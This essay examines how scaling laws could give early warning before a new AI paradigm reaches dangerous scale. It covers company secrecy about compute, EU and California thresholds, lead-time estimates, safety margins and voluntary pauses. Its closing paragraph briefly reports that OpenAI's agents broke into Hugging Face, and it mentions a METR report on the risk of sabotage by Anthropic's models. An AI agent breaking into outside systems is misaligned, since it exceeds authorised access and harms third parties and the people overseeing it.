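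The same help would speed up the paradigm itself. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the Kirgis study, the researchers expect AI to make quick progress on tasks with a clear measure of success, such as making existing systems more efficient. Developers of a new paradigm would have many such tasks. If a scaling law normally appeared 12 months after the first demonstration and the paradigm reached dangerous scale at 24 months, people would have 12 months to act. If AI halved both times, they would have six. To keep the 12 months, researchers would have to publish the law on the day of the first demonstration.

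## What AI companies keep secret about scaling

A company can know how a new method scales long before the public does. Khatri and colleagues published the first large public study of reasoning training in October 2025, but OpenAI had shown its own scaling curves 13 months earlier, when it launched its first reasoning model, o1. Outsiders could see from those curves that more training helped, but not how much compute it took.

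### Reading the o1 charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the launch post for o1, charts the model's accuracy on AIME problems against training compute and, separately, against inference compute, which the model uses while working on an answer. Accuracy rises smoothly in both charts, but the compute axes have no numbers. OpenAI doesn't explain the omission, though it cites "competitive advantage" as one of several reasons for hiding o1's raw chains of thought from users. When OpenAI (2025) launched o3, it reported another tenfold increase in training compute, again without an absolute figure.

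Ord could still work out the slopes because each axis seemed to cover almost exactly a hundredfold range, which a later version of the charts with relative numbers confirmed. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33 to 66 percent with more training compute, roughly half as much as it rose with more inference compute. Matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute therefore takes four tenfold increases in training compute instead of two, which gives his figure of 10,000.

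The table shows how much this estimate depends on the exact slope. The o3 figures come from a chart in o3's launch video, which used a different version of AIME.

| Slope taken from | Increase in compute | Accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase | Compute for a 60-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 chart, inference | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 points | 100 times |
| o1 chart, training | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 points | 4,300 times |
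| o3 chart, training | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 points | 7,400 times |
| Ord's rule of thumb, training | – | – | 15 points | 10,000 times |

The three training estimates are within a factor of 2.4 of each other, so misreading the charts is probably not a serious problem. The two training charts aren't independent, though, because both include o1's training. As a further check, Ord compared o1 and o3 at different thinking lengths. o3 matched o1's scores with about a third as many tokens, which is what the slopes predict for ten times the training compute. Ord found a similar gap between o3 and GPT-5, but that check is weaker because it assumes GPT-5 had ten times o3's training compute.

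The inference slope has better support, because anyone who pays to use a model can vary the length of its reasoning. Ord found about the same slope in data on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and in OpenAI models' scores on ARC-AGI puzzles. Outsiders can't rerun a company's training, and all the evidence for the training slope comes from OpenAI.

Epoch AI objected in February 2026 that Ord had read the slopes from a few points on axes without numbers, and that scaling trends often depend on details outsiders can't see. More importantly, it objected that a better training method can change the slope. It cited a study, run at much lower compute, in which one method's slope was more than twice that of GRPO. If OpenAI's slope doubled, a 60-point gain would take 100 times the training compute instead of 10,000 times. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient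 for o1 and o3, when it was a small part of the total cost, and that methods have probably improved a lot since. Ord's estimate therefore describes OpenAI's first two reasoning models reasonably well but is a poor basis for forecasting later ones.

### What the missing numbers hide

Even an exact slope doesn't give a forecast without a starting point. Suppose a regulator learns that a company will spend 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning with the method behind o1, and that accuracy rises by 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The published chart would look the same whether the run that scored 33 percent used 10^22 or 10^24 FLOP, but the new model should score about 78 percent in the first case and only 48 percent in the second.

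The starting point also affects how long a company can afford to keep scaling up. In one of Ord's examples, reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, so increasing it tenfold raises total compute by only 9 percent. Once the two use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. Someone who knows only the slope can't tell which situation a company is in.

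### What companies disclose

AI companies disclose little about compute, especially the companies whose models are thought to have used the most. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information, nine of them about compute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero on all nine. Only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute used in their final training runs.

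The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the drop alone doesn't show that companies became more secretive, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made some of the others stricter. Other signs do suggest that transparency declined. AI21 Labs published a training compute figure in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the same project, the share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 to 30 percent. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model and that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 was significantly delayed.

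None of the 100 indicators covers scaling results, so a company could get a perfect score without publishing any fitted curves. IBM, which scored 95, estimated that one of its models cost $10 million, including $2 million to search for good training settings and $2 million for the final pretraining run. Preparatory experiments can therefore cost as much as the run they prepare for, but these figures don't show what IBM learned from them.

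Companies rarely give detailed reasons for this secrecy. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size and training compute. Anthropic and Google have defended withholding some information on security grounds. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies see compute as a competitive advantage because they have invested so much in it, but this is the researchers' inference.

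The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts intellectual property, competition and security as legitimate reasons for keeping training data private, but warns that secrecy can hide problematic practices. The same reasons could justify withholding a scaling law, but a company could also cite them to withhold a forecast that its next model will be dangerous.

### Who can make a forecast

A developer can forecast its next model's performance from its own small runs, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. But without its competitors' data, it may not know that one of them has found a method whose performance improves faster with scale.

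A large rival can fit its own curve once it knows that a method is worth trying. Rivals could see that from the o1 charts, even without numbers on the axes. DeepSeek released R1 four months after the o1 launch and described how it had trained the model. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how far its work had progressed before that launch, so it's unclear how much the missing numbers delayed DeepSeek.

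Outside researchers can fit curves to open models, but those curves may not apply to a company's private base model and training recipe. Copying the private system is too expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that such costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Leading companies also have internal models more capable than the ones they release, so outsiders may be studying outdated systems.

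A regulator usually has no large training runs of its own. It can test finished models, but by then it is too late to forecast their performance. It can also estimate compute from public information such as chip purchases, though it would still need to know how well the company's method turns compute into performance. Unlike a researcher, a regulator may have the legal power to ask for the company's scaling curve.

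### The case for secrecy and the case against

Competitors can learn from a published scaling law that a method keeps working at larger scale, how much compute it needs and how to divide that compute. If the method could produce dangerous systems, keeping the law private might delay imitators and leave more time to develop safeguards. Publishing information about compute could also intensify competition. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that this information could reveal a new pretraining run well before the model is released. Rivals might also speed up their own AI research if they learned that a company was moving a lot of compute to internal use.

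Withholding a scaling curve delays universities more than large rivals. A company with 10,000 GPUs similar to those used for ScaleRL could repeat its 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments in 40 hours, while a university group with 64 would need about 260 days. Both would need longer in practice, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Withholding the training recipe probably delays rivals more than withholding the curve, since they would have to find a stable method before they could measure how it scales.

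Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could correct both the Kaplan and the Chinchilla scaling laws because the results were public. An error in a private law might go unnoticed until a large model turned out much more capable than its developer expected. Companies can also choose which results to show. A launch post is likely to include a benchmark on which the model improves steadily and leave out one on which it doesn't, so outsiders may think the method is more predictable than it is.

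Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish general summaries about the models they use internally and give sensitive details to regulators or other trusted parties under confidentiality agreements. There is some precedent for this, since Anthropic gave METR internal materials and answered its questions for a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models.

The same arrangement could work for scaling laws. Before a large run, a company could give a regulator its fitted curve, the results of the small runs and a forecast, without revealing the full training recipe. The regulator could later compare the forecast with the result. But independent researchers couldn't check confidential reports for errors, so the regulator would need its own experts to check the fit.

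### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for developers of general-purpose models, and a 2025 code of practice gives guidance on meeting them. For the most advanced models, the code covers evaluations, risk assessment, security and incident reporting. According to Charnock and colleagues, one measure is for developers to describe how a model has been used and is expected to be used, including in developing other models.

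The code also asks companies to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built, and to justify the estimate. This comes closest to requiring a forecast before a model exists. A scaling law could be part of the justification, but companies can base their estimates on other methods, such as surveys or forecasts made with other developers.

California's SB 53 covers safety frameworks and incident reporting. It also requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and to submit summaries every quarter. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what companies should disclose about internal use. Even if they did, a report on internal use would describe an existing model and wouldn't normally include forecasts for models the company hasn't trained yet.

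Both sets of rules also rely on compute thresholds that small experiments don't reach. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26. The largest compute budget in the Chinchilla sweep was about 1/3,300 of the European threshold. A company could therefore fit a complete scaling law for a new paradigm before any model of that kind crossed either threshold, although the rules might already apply to the company because of its other models.

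In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on government access to powerful models before their public release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the order allows 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Such a review can find dangerous abilities in a finished model, but it can't warn of them before training.

The White House accord of September 2026 could eventually let outsiders see earlier work. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that standards for internal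 controls and board reviews are due in January. These news accounts don't mention scaling results. Auditors might still ask for them, but their access will depend on the standards and on their contracts with the companies.

The accord is also nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and companies have an uneven record on voluntary promises. Wan and colleagues cite a study of 16 companies that had made security commitments to the Biden administration. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they protected their models from theft. Some companies made new disclosures when the transparency index included a direct question about this, and 8 of the 13 companies it scored now describe their measures. A specific request for scaling results might therefore lead to more disclosure than a general promise to be transparent.

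## How much warning time and safety margin remain

A public scaling law is useful as a warning only if it appears before developers reach dangerous scale. The lead time is therefore the time they take to get there, minus the time researchers take to find the law:

lead time = (orders of magnitude from debut to dangerous scale ÷ orders gained per year) − time to find the law

Suppose a paradigm debuts at 1/10,000 of the compute at which it would become dangerous, and the first public scaling law appears 13 months later, as it did for reasoning training. If developers multiply the paradigm's compute by 4 every year, which is about how fast Epoch AI found total training compute growing, they reach the dangerous level in 6.6 years, about 5.5 years after the scaling law appears. If they multiply it by 10 every four months, they reach it in 16 months, 3 months after the scaling law appears.

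A developer with enough chips might also go straight from the debut to a run at dangerous scale. There would then be no lead time unless somebody had made the forecast before that run.

| Gap between debut and dangerous scale | Lead time at 4 times a year | Lead time at 10 times every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 orders | 27 months | None (law 5 months late) |
| 3 orders | 47 months | None (law 1 month late) |
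| 4 orders | 67 months | 3 months |
| 6 orders | 107 months | 11 months |

The gap is the least certain number in the calculation, because nobody knows at what scale any paradigm becomes dangerous. It probably also changes with the base model, the available tools and the compute spent on each answer. An error of one order of magnitude in the gap changes the lead time by 20 months at the slower growth rate and by 4 months at the faster one. At the faster rate, the law is ready in time only if the gap is larger than 3.25 orders of magnitude, or about 1,800-fold. If every gap from one to seven orders of magnitude is equally likely, the chance of that is 63 percent.

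Developers also progress faster than the growth in raw compute suggests, because they learn to use compute more efficiently. If efficiency triples every year while compute quadruples, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and the lead time for a gap of four orders of magnitude falls from 5.5 years to 2.6.

### What happened with reasoning training

The faster growth rate comes from OpenAI's first two reasoning models, o1 and o3. Epoch AI counts four months between them, and o3 used ten times as much reasoning compute. The same increase took seven months if measured from the paradigm's debut in September 2024. At that pace, a gap of four orders of magnitude would leave 15 months of warning instead of 3, so the estimate depends heavily on a single pair of models.

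Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that the rapid growth in compute for reasoning training would slow within about a year, probably by 2026. Once reasoning training used as much compute as the largest training runs, it could grow only as fast as training compute overall.

A rough calculation gives a similar date. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training used 6×10^23 FLOP and that the largest training runs used over 10^26, at least 2.2 orders of magnitude more. If reasoning compute grew by 3 orders of magnitude a year and the largest runs by 0.6, a 2.2-order gap would close in about 11 months. R1 came out in January 2025, so reasoning training would have reached the scale of the largest runs around the end of that year.

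At least one developer scaled reinforcement learning to pretraining levels sooner. xAI's July 2025 launch post, *Grok 4*, describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI used ten times as much compute for this stage as it had for Grok 3. The coding company Cursor later went further with a smaller product. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and that the later training stages used more compute than pretraining had.

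Neither xAI nor Cursor gives a figure in FLOP, and Cursor's base model may have been far smaller than the largest ones. But Epoch AI's prediction of convergence was about right, though slightly too slow for xAI.

xAI's announcement came 10 months after the debut of reasoning training, and Khatri and colleagues published the first large public scaling study 3 months after that. If reasoning training had become dangerous when it reached the scale of pretraining, the public law would have been 3 months late. OpenAI could have made a forecast much earlier, because the results in its o3 chart already covered four orders of magnitude in reasoning compute.

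Epoch AI also thought that progress might slow after the two kinds of training converged, but there is no clear sign of this yet. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist looks at the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The best models' scores began rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and have kept roughly that pace. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up only in late 2025.

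*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports a METR estimate that Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. nostalgebraist asks whether the acceleration is simply the speed-up from reasoning training, arriving later at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

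The speed-up may not carry over to the next paradigm if it came from reasoning training, but if it came from AI assistance, the next paradigm could develop faster from the start. If developers crossed the four-order gap twice as fast as in the 5.5-year example and the scaling law still took 13 months to establish, the lead time would fall to 27 months.

### Compute that already exists

The main argument for expecting a sudden jump, made in Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, is that a new paradigm would have today's data centres available from the start. If language models stop improving, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while companies try ideas they already have, after which scaling would continue from where it left off.

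He also thinks a new paradigm could arrive soon. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years has an s/(t + s) chance of being replaced within the next s years. Transformers are nine years old, so the rule gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years. This forecast is crude, but it is a reason not to assume a new paradigm is decades away.

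OpenAI already has enough compute to go from a run of 10^22 FLOP to one of 10^26 without any new construction. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that its supply was growing about fourfold a year. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second. At 30 percent of that speed, a tenth of OpenAI's chips could complete the smaller run in about three minutes and the larger one in 23 days.

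A company could redirect some of those chips from their other uses. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. At two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12 and 23 percent. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A company that paused most of this work could make its final run several times larger than usual.

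But the same figures also suggest that companies will probably do small and medium runs before a large one, even though outsiders may never see them. Companies spend so much on experiments because they want to know what works before they commit to a large run. The 23-day run above would take about 93 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $185 million at $2 an hour, and few managers would risk that on a method tested only at a ten-thousandth of the scale.

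New methods also need engineering before they can use so much compute. For Grok 4, xAI built new infrastructure, made training six times more compute-efficient and collected checkable training problems in many new subjects. Epoch AI points out that suitable problems are limited and that side experiments may cost far more than the main run. More chips also can't fix an unstable training recipe, like the one Khatri and colleagues started from.

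Reasoning training suggests that these obstacles take months to overcome. At xAI, it reached the scale of pretraining 10 months after its public debut, helped by existing data centres and strong commercial pressure. It was also an extra stage for models that companies already knew how to build. A paradigm that replaced those models might take longer, unless AI systems did much of the engineering.

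The new paradigm's compute will probably grow quickly until it matches today's largest runs, and more slowly after that. Suppose dangerous scale is four orders of magnitude above the debut, but only the first two fit within existing compute. If compute grows 10 times every four months, the first two take 8 months. If it then grows 4 times a year, the last two take another 40. Subtracting 13 months for the scaling law leaves a lead time of 35 months, compared with 3 months if all four orders fit within existing compute. The most important question for a forecaster may be whether dangerous scale is above or below the largest run that companies can already carry out.

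Compute growth in the slower phase could slow further. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple their supply every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80 percent of the total within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production. If it tripled each year instead of quadrupling, each tenfold increase would take 25 months instead of 20.

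The length of the training run can add some warning time. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. If a developer jumps straight to a nine-month run, researchers could still publish a forecast while it is under way, although the model might become dangerous before the run ends.

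### How much error a margin has to absorb

A forecast can arrive in time and still be wrong about the scale at which a system becomes dangerous. Developers can allow for this by keeping a safety margin, a gap in compute or capability between their current system and the predicted danger point. The margin has to be larger than the likely error in the forecast.

In Wang and colleagues' fit for autoregressive language models, loss falls as compute to the power of −0.062. If that exponent were off by 0.004, the predicted loss would be off by a factor of 10^(0.004×4), or 1.04, after extrapolating over four orders of magnitude of compute. Because the curve is so flat, that error in loss corresponds to a factor of 10^(0.016/0.062), or 1.8, in compute. If the true curve were steeper than the fitted one, the system would reach the dangerous level with little more than half the predicted compute.

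The table converts this and other errors into time. The exponent error of 0.012 is the difference between the two published estimates for masked diffusion. The last row comes from the earlier example of a new method overtaking an old one.

| Source of error | Error in compute | Time at 4 times a year | Time at 10 times every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent off by 0.004 over four orders | 1.8-fold | 5 months | 1 month |
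| DeepMind's Elo forecast for Craftax at 10^19 FLOP | 2.3-fold | 7 months | 6 weeks |
| Exponent off by 0.012 over four orders | 5.9-fold | 15 months | 3 months |
| Overtaking point, with the new exponent known to ±0.005 | 40-fold range | 32 months | 6 months |

At the faster growth rate, an exponent error of 0.012 is enough to use up the whole 3-month lead time in the four-order example.

Choosing the wrong type of curve can be worse than any of these. In the earlier example of a line and a sigmoid that matched over the fitted range, suppose the system becomes dangerous at a pass rate of 70 percent. The line reaches 70 percent at about 11 times the largest fitted budget, but the sigmoid levels off at 60 percent. A forecaster who wrongly chose the sigmoid would see no danger at any scale and no reason to keep a margin. Measuring the sigmoid's constants more accurately wouldn't help. The forecaster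 would need to either do a larger run to distinguish the curves or plan for the more dangerous one.

### Company buffers and legal thresholds

Some early company policies included safety margins. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (raw compute adjusted for improvements in efficiency), with a sixfold safety buffer. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of further training. Both companies have since revised these policies, but the numbers are a useful guide to the margins developers had in mind.

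A sixfold buffer would cover any one of the first three errors in the table, though it would barely cover the third. It would not cover the fortyfold range or a wrong choice of curve.

A new paradigm also makes it unclear which compute to count when deciding when to test a model. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and a company tests its models whenever total training compute quadruples. If pretraining compute stays the same, reinforcement learning compute can grow about 300-fold before the next test. If it grows tenfold every four months, that takes 10 months, about as long as reasoning training took to reach pretraining scale at xAI.

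Effective compute is meant to avoid this problem, but it works only if the company knows how much pretraining a given amount of reinforcement learning is equivalent to. The company would have to measure this for each new paradigm, and the answer could differ between tasks. Testing on a fixed schedule is simpler and works for any paradigm. With tests every three months, compute would grow 5.6-fold between tests even at the faster rate, which is just within a sixfold buffer.

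Legal thresholds have a similar weakness. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that most rules for advanced AI assume that capabilities come mainly from larger pretraining runs. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the cumulative compute used for training. Caputo thinks regulators would have to interpret that wording quite broadly to cover the source of a reasoning model's abilities. A model that improves by using more compute to answer each question may need no extra training compute.

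Compute thresholds can also be far too high for a more efficient paradigm. Byrnes's estimate for a brain-like system that reaches human level, 2×10^22 FLOP, is a five-hundredth of the European threshold. Even current models may fall below the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP in California's SB 53. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Anthropic's chief science officer as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that in training, though the company may not count compute as the law does.

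Some rules are less tied to one paradigm. The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, regardless of its training compute. Caputo warns that this approach works best when regulators have only a few leading companies to watch, and a new paradigm could bring in many more.

A rule can also cover the hardware. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold for data centres capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. This kind of rule applies whatever the chips are training, but it would miss a paradigm that needs few chips. A data centre at the threshold, running at 30 percent of its peak speed, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 39 days, so a regulator would have to act within weeks of the start.

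### How long a response takes

Even a correct warning is of little use if it comes too late for developers and governments to respond. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted more time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

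If a paradigm's compute grows 4-fold a year, it grows only 17 percent in six weeks, far too little to cover even the 1.8-fold error above. If it grows 10-fold every four months, it grows 2.2-fold in six weeks. A delay that affects only one large run may offset less growth than this, because research can continue in the meantime.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The median estimate is that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

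*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that includes limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. One proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures model to estimate how long such periods would delay superintelligence.

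| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

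The figures assume that companies keep to the waiting periods as AI becomes more advanced. The delays are fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so they don't confirm each other, and that model's inputs are very uncertain.

In an earlier essay that Gould and Bostock quote, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China. A lead time of 5.5 years would be long enough for Amodei's extra year or two and perhaps for what Lifland describes, but 3 months would be too short for either. With only 3 months, companies and governments would have to agree beforehand on what forecast would make them stop.

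Companies can stop training quickly when they have a strong enough reason. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's pause followed a decision to raise its own standards. Neither company has said that a scaling forecast played any part in its decision.
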